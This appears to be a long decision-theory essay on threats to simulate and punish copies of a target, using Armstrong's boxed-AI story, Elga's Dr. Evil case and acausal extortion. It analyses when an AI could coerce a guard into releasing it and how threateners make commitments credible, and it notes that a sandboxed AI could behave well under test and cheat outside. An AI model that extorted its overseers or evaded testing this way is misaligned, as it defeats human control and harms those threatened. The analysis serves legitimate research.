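The AI could avoid learning how the copies respond by building a device that runs them and punishes those that refuse, without reporting any result. (A threatener may have strategic reasons for making a demand without knowing how the target will respond.) But the device still has to distinguish refusal from compliance to punish only the copies that refuse, so the AI lacks the answer only because it has chosen not to read it.

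A threatener may not learn whether the target refuses until it is too late to reconsider. In Elga's example, the defence force has a physical duplicate, Dup, who lives through the same ten minutes as Dr. Evil, so it sees what Dup does only as Dr. Evil makes his own choice. A threatener that promises to make its copies next year won't know until then. But in every version with exact copies, the threatener can know by the time it punishes anyone, because a copy is punished for refusing, and its refusal shows that the original refuses too.

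Simulating the target once is enough only if the simulation ends. A target might try to protect itself by simulating the threatener before it answers, but then the threatener would be simulating the target simulating the threatener, and so on. *Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025) uses this regress to argue that if one agent can perfectly predict another, the second can't perfectly predict the first. It says that a stronger agent "contains" a weaker one when it can easily predict everything the weaker one will do, including how it will react to attempts to predict it. The threatener needs much less, since it only has to know how the target will answer one message. If the target gets stuck in the regress and never answers, the threatener can set a deadline and count silence as refusal.

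*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out what another will do. In its example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, she loses her savings. For $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own), Bobble tells its AI to steal 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. If she always checked, Bobble would have no reason to steal, and she would be wasting her $7,000. A threatener that is already running copies of its target spends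 nothing extra to look at their answers, so it doesn't share Alice's reason for sometimes not checking.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI can't tell it is in the sandbox, or at least can't act on that knowledge. Otherwise it could cooperate there and steal outside. An agent that could recognise simulations could hide its policy from a threatener in the same way. That same ability would also make the threat fail, because the agent's copies could comply and escape punishment while the original refused.

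### What different amounts of knowledge allow

A threatener may know less than the target's whole program, and what it can do depends on how much less.

| What the threatener has | What it can learn | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the target's program and state | the answer to any message | run copies that leave the target unsure which instance it is |
| only the answer to this message | whether this threat would work | decide whether to send the message |
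| only statistics about similar agents | the share s that complies | estimate the odds, and perhaps make look-alikes |

A threatener with the target's program and state can test many messages. In habryka's model, an agent that wants to exploit another first gathers information about the other's internal workings, then uses a model of it to make predictions, and then searches for inputs that reliably produce the behavior it wants. If an AI's threat fails on the first copy of Dave, the AI can restart the copy and try a smaller demand, a harsher punishment, or no threat at all. Dave may be immune to threats and still open the box for someone who flatters him. His refusal of one message therefore reveals only one entry in his policy, but the AI can find others by testing more messages on the copy.

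A threatener might instead know only whether the target would give in, perhaps because someone else ran the simulation and passed on the result. It is then in much the same position as the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who can act on a forecast of your choice but has no copy of you to run. The threatener can avoid threatening a target that would refuse, but it can't run the copies that the threat mentions, so it is bluffing if it makes the threat anyway.

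A threatener can do even less with only statistics about guards. If it knows that 30% of them comply, it can predict roughly how many of a thousand will open their boxes, but it can't tell whether Dave will open his, and it can't use the percentage to make a copy of him.

### Copies that answer differently

In a comment on Armstrong's story, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would always press a reset button in such a situation, so an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know the threat was pointless. Another commenter replied that the AI could threaten to simulate a large number of people very like Yudkowsky who don't press the button. The commenter thought this wouldn't give Yudkowsky a significant chance of being in a box, though it "could still get ugly". These people would be hostages, like the copies in the AI's first message to Dave. Someone who cared about them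 might want to save them, but wouldn't need to fear being one of them.

Bayes' rule shows how far this goes. Let a be the probability that the original feels inclined to refuse on reading the message, and b the probability that a *near-copy* does, meaning a simulated person with the same memories but a somewhat different program. Before consulting its own inclination, the target gives equal credence to each of the N + 1 positions. It then finds that it is inclined to refuse. Its credence that it is the original becomes

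a / (a + N × b).

In the example, with 1,000 near-copies and an original that is certain to feel inclined to refuse, a self-interested target faces these losses:

| b | Credence in being the original | Loss from complying | Loss from refusing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | about 1 | about 10 | comply |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | about 2 | about 10 | comply |
| 0.1 | 1% | about 9.9 | about 9.9 | either |
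| 0.01 | 9% | about 91 | about 9 | refuse |
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | refuse |

The general condition for complying is N × b × L > a × D. Only near-copies that share the target's inclination count toward the threat, so a threat using a thousand near-copies with b = 0.01 is as strong as one using ten exact copies.

The target can't work out *a* just by observing that it wants to refuse, because that would assume it is the original. But it can use its memories, which on Elga's account are still good evidence of what the original is like, even for someone who may not be the original. A near-copy of Dave that the AI had built to comply would remember a lifetime of stubbornness and yet be willing to press the button. A target that had no idea how the near-copies differed from the original would have to treat *a* and *b* as equal, and could learn nothing from its own inclination.

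Near-copies therefore don't offer the threatener an easy way to create doubt without learning the policy. If they answer as the original would, they give away its answer, and they needn't be very accurate to do so. Suppose that each of a thousand near-copies had only a 60% chance of answering as Dave would, and that their errors were independent. The majority answer would then be wrong less than once in a billion times. (Errors that all the near-copies shared wouldn't cancel out like this.)

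A threatener might be able to succeed without knowing Dave's policy. Suppose it has his memories but doesn't know how he makes decisions, so it gives the near-copies decision procedures taken from people in general, half of whom refuse. Then b is 0.5, and a stubborn Dave has reason to comply even though the threatener has learned nothing about his policy. But besides his inclination to refuse, Dave can notice which reasons occur to him and how he weighs them, and compare this with how he remembers Dave reasoning in the past. If the near-copies are a hundred times less likely than Dave to refuse for just those reasons, he should refuse. To prevent this, the threatener would have to reproduce his reasoning, which would also reveal whether he refuses. A target with poor insight into its own reasoning would still be vulnerable.

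### Agents that use randomness

A target could also make itself harder to predict by randomizing its answer. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simulations that reveal what an agent will do from those that reveal only the probabilities of its possible actions.

In one example, Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, who can simulate it. If the robot draws its move from an internal random number generator, she may learn only that each move has a probability of one third, which is useless to her. If she can also predict the generator, she knows the move and wins every time. If Bob instead picks at random among a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, simulating the robot he sends tells her its move even if she can't predict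 a random number generator.

Whether a threatener can predict a target that randomizes depends on when the randomness enters. If the "random" numbers come from a formula whose starting value is part of the target's state, a copy produces the same numbers, and the threatener learns what the target will do. If the target tossed a coin last year to decide what sort of agent to be, a copy made today reveals the result. But if every instance draws fresh noise after reading the message, the threatener can learn only a probability, which it can work out from the program or estimate by running copies. A thousand runs would usually give an estimate within three percentage points.

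So copying always gives the threatener the target's policy, but doesn't always show what the original will do. A testing threatener, which drops the threat if the answer is "refuse", would need another rule for a target that refuses 70% of the time.

Knowing only the probability that an agent will do something can be much less useful than knowing whether it will. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice gains $20,000 if she trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates, and loses $100,000 if it cheats. She can pay $2,000 for a simulation that tells her its probability of cheating. Bob would do better with a robot that cheats 1% of the time than with one that never cheats, because Alice would still trust it. He can keep raising the probability until it reaches one in six, when trusting the robot gains her nothing on average. By then the simulation isn't worth $2,000 to her, so she stops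 paying for it. Bob then has no reason to send an honest robot, and she walks away. Unlike Bob, a target wants to discourage the other party, but a threatener who knew only the odds would also have to gamble on what the target would do.

Choosing at random doesn't remove the target's doubt about whether it is the original. Every instance has the same chance of refusing, so a and b are equal, and a coin that comes up "refuse" is no evidence of being the original. Choosing at random also doesn't help a self-interested target once real copies exist. In the example, the target loses about 1 if it complies and about 10 if it refuses, so it loses about 5.5 on average if it tosses a fair coin.

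### When are two computations alike enough?

Some targets comply because they believe their own choice determines what their copies do. This is fairly easy to accept for exact copies, but for near-copies someone has to decide how similar a copy must be for the belief to hold.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a close relative of updateless decision theory. Their agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best, given that the function has the same output wherever it is computed. They compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two calculators that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, even if they are far apart and built differently. A flaw in the model or some randomness in the agent weakens this connection without ending it. Two calculators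 that just happen to be the same color have no such connection, because if one had been a different color, the other would still be the color it is.

Most near-copies fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the original refuses because it never gives in to threats, while a near-copy refuses because it never believes what it reads on a screen. Both refuse, but if the original changed its mind about threats, the near-copy would still refuse. If the near-copy instead has the same principles as the original but is slightly more afraid of pain, it is unclear whether a change of mind in the original would carry over. Requiring the programs to match line for line would be too strict, because renaming a variable would then make two otherwise identical agents irrelevant to each other.

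Yudkowsky and Soares call working out which things depend on an agent's decision in this way "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents the theory as a version of causal decision theory in which the agent chooses a rule instead of an act and uses logical instead of physical causation. Choosing a rule isn't enough to make the agent cooperate with a twin, because its rule doesn't physically cause the twin's. The agent has to treat the twin's rule as a logical consequence of its own, which would require something like a formal theory of logical causation.

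The problem matters most to a target that adds up the rewards of all its instances. If it cares about a thousand near-copies, and its choice determines the answers of a share m of them, it should comply when m × N × L > D. In the example, m must exceed 0.1, but nobody has a general way to calculate m. A self-interested causal reasoner can decide without knowing m, because it only has to consider whether it might be one of the near-copies and what would happen to it if it were.

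It is easier to measure how often two agents agree than how much one's choice depends on the other's. In the board game Othello, *self similarity experiment* compares its author's choices in 2020 with those from 2015. The author chose the same move in 57% of positions, and in 76% the old move was among those they considered plausible in 2020. This is one person playing one game, and two good players who have never met may also agree on an obvious move. Such figures could help a threatener that only wants to predict its target, but the target can't use them to work out how many of its near-copies would change their minds if it did.

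### Could the threatener do without the knowledge?

A threatener could lie about having copies. Elga and Armstrong both stipulate that it isn't lying, but a real threatener might be. A bluffer doesn't need to know anything about the target's policy, as long as the target believes the bluff.

How confident the target must be that the copies exist depends on how severe the punishment is. In the example, a self-interested target should comply only if it is more than about 99.1% confident after reading the message. If each punished copy lost 1,000,000 instead of 10, 0.1% confidence would be enough. A bluffer therefore does better by threatening a severe punishment than by claiming a huge number of copies.

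The sender might also try to prove that it can simulate the target. Suppose the target starts out 10% confident of this, and the sender then correctly predicts its answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would succeed once in 1,024 tries, so the target's confidence should rise to about 99.1%, which is only just enough in the example. If an ordinary shrewd guesser could get each answer right 80% of the time, the target's confidence should rise only to 51%. But a sender that can make such predictions can probably also predict whether the target will give in, so stronger evidence that it could create the copies is also stronger evidence that it knows what they would do.

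Another objection is that the threatener could learn the policy by proof, without simulating anyone. This is true. Kovařík and colleagues mention reading an AI's source code and reasoning about it as an alternative to running a copy. If the first line of a program makes it refuse every demand that comes with a threat, anyone who reads that line knows the answer. So a threatener can know the policy without copying the target, although it can't make exact copies without being able to know the policy. A short proof doesn't give the target any reason to doubt where it is, because nothing in the proof has the target's experiences. (A prediction that went through every step of the target's thinking might amount to running it.)

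Readers of Armstrong's story also objected that an AI with only a text terminal couldn't learn enough about Dave to copy him. If the AI already had a complete model of everybody, a short chat could identify Dave, because picking out one of eight billion people takes only 33 bits of information. Without such a model, the AI would learn far too little from the chat about his childhood, his habits and the taste of his breakfast. The objection is much weaker when the target is a program and the threatener already has its code and current state.

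If the AI invented a guard's whole life instead of copying a real guard's memories, the invented guard would have no way of knowing. But the real guard, whoever he is, would have different memories, so the invented guard's answers would reveal nothing about his. For someone who remembers being Dave, "I am the real Dave, and the AI couldn't copy me" and "the AI invented Dave" describe two different possible worlds, so Elga's principle doesn't require Dave to take the second hypothesis seriously. He can dismiss it as he would the hypothesis that he is a lone brain in a vat.

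Dave will usually have to judge the message without being sure what the sender can do. Suppose his policy is to refuse, and he thinks that out of 100 such senders, 90 are bluffing, five are testing threateners and five are committed ones. If the sender is bluffing, there are no copies and Dave loses nothing by refusing. If it is a testing threatener, he is reading the message in a trial run, and the sender will drop the threat when he refuses. He is in danger only if the sender is committed. Averaged over all 100 senders, he would lose about 0.5 by refusing in the example, but at least 900 by complying, because he is probably the original facing a bluffer. If the punishment were 1,000,000, however, he would lose about 50,000 on average by refusing, and a one in twenty chance of facing a committed threatener would give him reason to comply.

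## Why must the threatener punish even when it knows the threat has failed?

A committed threatener would punish Dave's copies even after learning that Dave himself is going to refuse. A threat based on exact copies has no force without this commitment, even though the punishment looks like pointless spite.

Suppose the threatener in the running example shows its message to the first of its thousand copies, and the copy refuses. If the program doesn't use randomness, the original and the other 999 copies will refuse too. The threatener can now pay 0.1 to take 10 from the first copy. Neither the original nor any other copy will see this, so it can't change anyone's answer. If the threatener punishes all thousand copies, it will have spent 100 and gained nothing.

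If the first copy complies instead, they all comply, and there is nobody to punish.

| The target's policy | Copies that refuse | Threatener's result if it punishes them | Threatener's result if it spares them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| comply | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| refuse | 1,000 | −100 | 0 |

So the threatener never both punishes a copy and gets what it wanted. Whatever the target's policy, the threatener does at least as well by sparing copies that refuse.

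The threatener can't avoid this by leaving the punishment to a device that doesn't report its results. It knows when it builds the device that if the device ever punishes anyone, the threat will have failed. (A threatener that builds such a device and leaves it running is a committed one, since nothing it learns later will stop the punishment.)

Punishing someone who refuses often helps the threatener. A gang that breaks one shopkeeper's windows may persuade the rest of the street to pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener can also carry out part of a threat to show that it is serious. With exact copies, it could punish ten of them and send the original a recording. But the recording changes the message, so copies that haven't seen it are no longer in the original's position. The threatener would have to show it to the remaining 990, and would learn from their answers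 whether it had worked. It could learn the same thing without hurting anyone by showing one copy a fake recording.

The argument depends on the program being deterministic, because with randomness the threatener no longer knows that the threat has failed. Suppose that every instance draws fresh noise after reading the message and refuses 70% of the time. About 700 copies refuse, and the threatener loses about 70 by punishing them, but there is a 30% chance that the original complies, which is worth 300 to the threatener. It could therefore gain overall despite punishing. But it would gain more by announcing the same punishments and not carrying them out, because the original's answer doesn't depend on what happens to the copies.

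### The last move

Any threat has some of this problem if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg observes that a threat is usually somewhat implausible because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off or be irrational.

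*extortion and trade negotiations* sets out the moves as a tree. The extorter either leaves things as they are or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or drops it. Surrender has to be the extorter's best outcome, or there would be no point in the threat, and carrying it out has to be worse for the extorter than dropping it. The running example fits these conditions. For a target that adds up the rewards of all its instances, the outcomes are:

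| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no threat | 0 | 0 |
| the target surrenders | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| the target resists and the threatener punishes | −10,000 | −100 |
| the target resists and the threatener drops the threat | 0 | 0 |

If the threatener is still free to choose once the target has resisted, it drops the threat, because 0 is better than −100. A target that foresees this resists, because 0 is better than −1,000, so the threat achieves nothing.

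An ordinary extorter has to make the threat to find out how the victim will respond, so it may have to decide whether to punish a refusal it didn't expect. A threatener with an exact copy of the victim can learn the response before making the threat.

Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat more plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the target unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. His example of the last is Hitler, who he says appeared irrational by being so. To see how a forfeit works, suppose the threatener deposits 150 with someone who will keep the money if any refusing copy escapes punishment. Punishing the copies costs 100, which is less than the 150 the threatener would lose by sparing them, so it punishes. Appearing irrational instead makes the target less sure that the threatener minds the cost of 100.

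### How likely must commitment be?

The target usually can't tell which kind of threatener it faces. Suppose it chooses a policy before reading anything, and it adds up the rewards of all its instances.

| The target's policy | Against a testing threatener | Against a committed threatener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| refuse | 0 | −N × L = −10,000 |
| comply | −D = −1,000 | −D = −1,000 |

A testing threatener sends its message to the original only if the trial copy complies, and the original then gives up 1,000. The original therefore receives the threat only because its policy is to comply. A trial copy that cares about the original even has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, because its refusal causes the threatener to drop the threat. A committed threatener, by contrast, doesn't change its plans in response to what it learns, so the original saves the copies 10,000 by giving up 1,000.

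If the threatener is committed with probability q, refusing loses q × N × L on average, while complying loses D either way. Complying is therefore better when

q > D/(N × L).

In the example, this means q must be above 10%. With a million copies instead of a thousand, q only has to be above 0.01%.

For a target that cares only about whichever instance it turns out to be, the threshold also depends on how many copies a testing threatener runs. If it runs all thousand, the threshold is still 10%. But a testing threatener needs only one copy to learn the answer, and if it runs only one, a target with a policy of complying has an even chance of being the original. Against that threatener, the target would lose about 500 on average by complying and nothing by refusing. Against a committed threatener, it would lose about 1 by complying and about 10 by refusing. Complying is then better only if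 q is above roughly 98%.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called this kind of threshold the "critical risk." He was considering whether the Soviet Union would launch a surprise nuclear attack on the United States, and the critical risk was the probability of an American attack at which the Soviets would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. It equals (a − c)/(a − b), where a is the value to the Soviets of waiting if no war comes, b is the value of waiting if the Americans strike, and c is the value of striking first. Refusing a threat resembles waiting, because both go well unless the other side attacks or punishes, and complying resembles striking first, because both accept a definite loss to avoid the risk of a greater one. With a = 0, b = −10,000 and c = −1,000, the critical risk is the same 10%.

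Ellsberg wanted the Soviet critical risk to be high. If it was low, the Soviets might find it rational to strike in response to the ambiguous signs of attack that any warning system occasionally produces. He therefore favored weapons that were hard to destroy, such as Polaris submarines, because they reduced the advantage of striking first. A threatener instead wants the target's critical risk to be low, because the lower it is, the less evidence the threatener needs to give that it is committed.

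The target can raise its critical risk by increasing what it would lose by giving in. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the potential victim does this by announcing publicly that she would never give in, so that she would lose credibility if she did. If such an announcement added 4,000 to D, the threshold in the example would rise from 10% to 50%.

### Pascal's mugging

A threatener could apparently overcome any fixed amount of doubt by claiming to have more copies. This resembles *Pascal's mugging*, in which an unarmed stranger threatens to use magic powers to hurt an astronomical number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying. But the harm multiplied by even a tiny probability that he isn't may outweigh the loss of your wallet, and if it doesn't, he can name a larger number.

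Whether claiming more copies helps the threatener depends on how quickly q falls as N rises. In the example, the target complies when q × N is greater than 100. If q is 50/N, the target refuses however many copies the threatener claims to have. If q is 1/√N, it refuses up to 10,000 copies and complies beyond that.

The mugger can name a larger number without losing anything, and so can a threatener that is bluffing. But a threatener that intends to carry out its threat would lose more by threatening more copies. It would lose 100 by punishing a thousand copies and 100,000 by punishing a million, which is a hundred times what it hoped to gain from the original. So the target has a specific reason to think that the larger the threat, the less likely the threatener is to be committed to it.

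This reason may or may not be strong enough. Suppose that, for any given sum, exactly half of the threateners willing to spend it on pointless punishment would spend twice as much. Then q halves each time N doubles, and the threatener gains nothing by claiming more copies. If the share is always 60% instead, a large enough number of copies will make the target comply. It is hard to see how anyone would know which share is closer to the truth. And if simulated punishment costs almost nothing, the target can't rely on the expense to limit the threat.

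### Elga's truthful letter and Yudkowsky's reset button

Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, while Yudkowsky said he would always reset the machine. They are answering different questions, because they assume different kinds of threatener.

Dr. Evil knows that the Philosophy Defense Force never lies. If the force were a testing threatener, it would let Dup go after watching him refuse, and its letter would have been false. A sender that always tells the truth can make this threat only if it is committed, so Elga in effect set q to 1 before Dr. Evil starts to reason. Armstrong did the same when he asked readers to suppose that Dave knows the AI is trustworthy.

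This choice was reasonable given Elga's aim. He separates what Dr. Evil should believe from how his beliefs and values should guide his actions, and most of the paper is about the first question. Having Dr. Evil suspect a bluff would have complicated the case without clarifying who he should think he is.

But the stipulation also hides how odd the force's behavior would be. If Dup hasn't surrendered after ten minutes, Dr. Evil hasn't either, and torturing Dup won't stop the bomb. If the laboratory is on Earth, the bomb may also leave little time for torture. The case gives no reason to expect the torture except that the force said it would happen. If Dr. Evil weren't sure the force would keep its word, he would have to estimate q. If surrendering would be a loss of 1,000 for him and the torture a loss of 10,000, he should surrender only if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the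 force would carry out the torture.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that can predict him won't threaten him. This assumes that the AI never does anything it knows to be pointless, which is true of a testing threatener. A committed one would also know that he'll press the reset button, but would punish the copies anyway. Resetting the AI wouldn't necessarily save them, because it could have run and punished them before he reached for the button.

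Yudkowsky also said that he would never find himself in this situation. Even if the threatener tests the threat first, that isn't true of everyone who remembers being him. Unless the AI can prove what he would answer, it has to show the message to at least one copy of him, which is then in this situation.

### The exchange of 2014

Commenters under *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* argued about the same assumption in 2014. The discussion began when Soares remarked that a causal agent that can rewrite itself will prepare for Newcomb-like problems it expects to face, because preparing now has effects later. But it won't prepare for a problem that began in its past, because nothing it does now can affect how that problem began. Soares suggested a short story in which people hunt for a rogue AI's original source code so they can put the AI in such a problem and regain control of it.

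One commenter thought the plan wouldn't work on a self-modifying causal agent. People who had its original code could mock it for starting out with code that the scenario punishes, but they could do nothing more. The commenter claimed that an updateless agent would be easier to control because, unlike a causal agent, it would change its behavior if you told it that you were going to simulate it and would punish the real agent if the simulation behaved badly.

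In this version, the simulation misbehaves and the original suffers, while the threats in Elga's and Armstrong's cases leave the original unharmed. An updateless agent chooses one policy for itself and the simulation, so it can avoid the punishment by choosing to behave well. A causal agent reasons that the simulation's behavior, rather than its own, determines whether the threatener punishes it. (This assumes that it is sure it's the real one. If it thought it might be the simulation, and it cared about the real one, it would have a causal reason to behave well, because bad behavior would then cause the punishment.)

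Another commenter replied that ignoring the threat isn't necessarily an advantage. A causal agent ignores it and suffers the punishment. An updateless agent changes its behavior only if the punishment is harsh enough to make that the better choice. Giving in makes an agent worse off only if it makes threats more likely. If an updateless agent knows that its opponents blackmail only agents that give in, it won't give in.

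According to a separate reply, the threat would work on an updateless agent only if the adversary chose to attempt extortion "regardless of the probability of success". On this view, the best strategy is usually to ignore extortion, which makes it pointless and so prevents it. A causal agent can't use this strategy, according to the reply, and always gives in to a single act of extortion.

The claims that causal agents always give in to extortion but ignore the simulation threat are consistent. In ordinary extortion, paying causes the extorter to hold back, so a causal agent that believes the threat has reason to pay. In the simulation threat, if the agent is certain that it isn't the simulation, its own good behavior doesn't cause the threatener to hold back.

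The next comment argued that if refusing works only against extorters who care whether they will succeed, then an extorter's best strategy is not to care. The commenter thought that many real extorters already act this way, and gave the example of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), whose makers can't find out in advance who will pay. Someone objected that this strategy is good only if enough victims pay, because an extorter that threatens everyone in a population that mostly refuses will start a war and lose it. The commenter replied that someone who always refuses would do just as badly among extorters who threaten everyone.

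Ransomware is a weak example of a threatener that punishes even when it knows the threat has failed. Its makers attack without knowing whether a particular victim will pay, and if the victim refuses, the files stay locked without any further effort from the attackers. Both kinds of threatener might be said to ignore the probability of success, but ransomware makers are gambling, while a threatener with exact copies knows the victim's answer and must use resources to carry out each punishment after a refusal. The updateless agent has reason to give in only if it thinks a threatener that would do this is likely enough.

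Another reply discussed *timeless decision theory*, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that is closely related to updateless decision theory. As this commenter understood it, a timeless agent refuses blackmail because giving in would encourage other rational agents to blackmail it. A causal agent can also see that refusing will be useful in the future, so it may rewrite itself to refuse. But the rewrite comes too late to influence blackmailers that have already committed themselves, so the new version might still give in to them.

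The reply was that refusing on principle helps only against blackmailers who read the agent's code before deciding whether to try, and only if they are more common than "anti-blackmailers", who would give money to agents they predict would have given in. Suppose each anti-blackmailer paid 1,000 and they were exactly as common as testing threateners who demanded 1,000. Complying would break even against the two groups, and even a small chance of meeting a committed threatener would make complying better than refusing. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that anti-blackmailers exist, but the example shows that a policy of refusing isn't automatically safe just because others can read it.

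The same commenter thought that timeless agents would do especially badly against each other. The threatener decides to go ahead whether or not the threat will work, the victim decides to ignore it, and they reach the worst possible outcome. In the running example, the copies lose 10,000, the threatener loses 100, and the original keeps the disputed 1,000.

### Simulators who act afterward

Some simulators might not exist until long after the original has decided. A civilisation in some later century, for example, might reconstruct Dave and run many exact copies of him through his conversation at the terminal, intending to punish each one that keeps the box closed. It can look up his decision in its records instead of testing him first. His copies will do whatever he did, so if he opened the box, there will be nobody to punish, and if he kept it closed, punishing them won't open it.

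This civilisation knows that the threat has failed before it runs any copies. If it is the kind of threatener that drops threats that won't work, it reads the record and does nothing. Only Dave's *expectation* of later punishment could have influenced him, and the civilisation can no longer change that expectation.

Soares's point about problems that began in the past also applies here. A causal agent built after Dave's decision has no causal reason to punish his copies, or commit to punishing them, to influence him. An agent that judges policies from a standpoint before Dave's decision might have a reason to punish, and so might one whose makers built it to punish.

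Rolf Nelson's plan has a simulator in a similar position. His friendly AI simulates a hostile AI that nobody in its own world built. If the simulated AI turns on mankind, this shows what the real one would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and switching off the simulation won't help the people in that other world. But switching it off frees computing time, whereas rewarding an AI that spares mankind means running the simulation until the AI reaches its goal. So the hostile AI has less reason to doubt the punishment for refusing than the reward for complying.

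Later simulators often appear in arguments about *acausal extortion*, in which the threatener and the target never communicate. The target realizes on its own that a distant or future agent might punish copies of it, and works out what that agent would want it to do. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it.

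Such an argument must show that a future agent could simulate the target and would have liked its help, and also that the agent would be willing to punish copies for a refusal it already knows about and can't change. Ruthlessness doesn't make an agent more likely to be willing to do so, because a ruthless agent with other goals would have better uses for its computers.

Since nobody sends a message, the target also has to guess what the threatener would demand. It can imagine an agent that punishes people for failing to help the basilisk, but it can also imagine one that punishes people for helping. Let q be the probability of a committed simulator that punishes refusing, and r the probability of one that punishes complying just as severely and in as many copies. Complying is then better only when

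(q − r) × N × L > D.

In the example, a q of 12% would normally be enough to make the target comply. But if r is 3%, the target should refuse, because complying would lose 1,300 on average and refusing would lose 1,200. An actual message gives the target some evidence about which choice would be punished. When the target has only imagined the threatener, it may have no good reason to think that q is larger than r.

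If the target thinks q is slightly larger, a large enough N will still outweigh what it loses by complying. A target that adds up the rewards of all its copies then faces Pascal's mugger again, except that it has to make up the enormous number itself.

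## When does it pay a threatener to commit itself to punishing refusers?

A threatener gains nothing by punishing a copy that has already refused, so a commitment to punish can pay only if it persuades enough targets to comply. Suppose that a committed threatener sends its message to many different targets and makes N copies of each. A share s of the targets comply, and each of those is worth G to the threatener. Each of the others costs it N × k in punishments. The threatener then does better than it would by threatening nobody when

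s × G > (1 − s) × N × k.

In the running example, the threatener gains G = 1,000 from each target that complies and loses 100 by punishing a thousand copies of each target that refuses. If 20% of targets comply, it gains an average of 200 per target and loses 80. If only 5% comply, it gains 50 and loses 95. It breaks even when 100/1,100 of targets, or about 9%, comply.

### How many copies should it threaten?

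If the threatener makes a million copies of each target, it loses 100,000 from a single refusal, as much as it gains from a hundred targets that comply. It then needs about 99% of targets to comply to break even. But more copies also make the threat stronger. A target that adds up the rewards of all its instances complies when it thinks the chance that the threatener has committed itself is greater than D/(N × L), which falls as the number of copies, N, rises.

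| Number of copies | Belief in commitment that the target needs | Share of compliers that the threatener needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 99% |

If targets readily believe a threatener, it should threaten to simulate few copies. If it could prove its commitment beyond doubt, 101 copies would be enough to give a target reason to comply, and the threatener would break even if 1% of targets complied. A threatener whose targets doubt it has to threaten to simulate many copies, and then it comes out ahead only if few targets refuse.

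The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), by contrast, says in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, because a successful threat does not have to be carried out. This is true only when every target complies, since the threatener then punishes no one and threatening with a million copies takes no more resources than threatening with a thousand.

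The two percentages also influence each other. If targets expect threateners to be committed, they comply, and a threatener gains by committing itself. If they expect bluffs, they refuse, and a committed threatener loses 100 each time. Either situation can persist with the same values of D, L, N, G and k, so these values alone don't determine whether a threatener gains by committing itself.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well. The threatener must stand to gain much more than it can lose. The target must stand to gain much less by resisting successfully than it would lose by resisting and being punished. Carrying out the threat must hurt the target much more than it hurts the threatener.

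| Ratio | Should be | With 1,000 copies | With 1,000,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| threatener's possible gain to its possible loss | high | 10 | 0.01 |
| target's possible gain to its possible loss, compared with giving in | low | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| harm to the target to cost for the threatener | high | 100 | 100 |

The threat with a thousand copies does well on all three ratios. Adding copies improves the target's ratio from the threatener's point of view, makes the threatener's own ratio much worse, and doesn't change the ratio of harm to cost, which is L/k.

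The same source treats a counterthreat as an addition to the threatener's losses from a refusal. Suppose Dave resets the AI whenever it threatens him and he refuses, and the AI loses 900 from each reset. It then loses 1,000 from a refusal instead of 100, so it needs half of all guards to comply rather than 9%.

### Why not look first?

A threatener with copies seems to have an easy way to avoid these losses. It could show one copy of each target a message that includes proof of its commitment. If the copy complied, the threatener would commit itself and send the same message to the original. If the copy refused, the threatener would leave that target alone, so it would never have to punish anyone.

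But this threatener is still only a testing threatener with a more elaborate message. When the copy reads the proof, the threatener hasn't bound itself yet, and it won't do so if the copy refuses. A target that understands the procedure has good reason to refuse, as it would against any testing threatener.

Commitment helps the threatener only if it binds itself before it learns the target's answer, so s in the formula is the share of all the targets it threatens, including those a test would have led it to avoid. A threatener with exact copies could easily run that test, so it has to make sure the result doesn't influence it.

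### Why must the target see the commitment?

Schelling illustrates commitment with a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

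The bet works only if the seller knows about it. If he doesn't, he may hold out for $17,000, and the buyer will lose a purchase he wanted to make. A secret commitment to punish has the same drawback. Suppose a threatener gains 1,000 from each target that complies and loses 100 for each one it punishes. Suppose also that 5% of targets comply with any such threat, but 60% comply if they can see that the threatener is committed. A bluffer makes an average of 50 per target, because it never punishes anyone. A threatener with a secret commitment must punish the 95% who refuse, so it loses 45 per target. One with a visible commitment punishes only 40% and makes 560.

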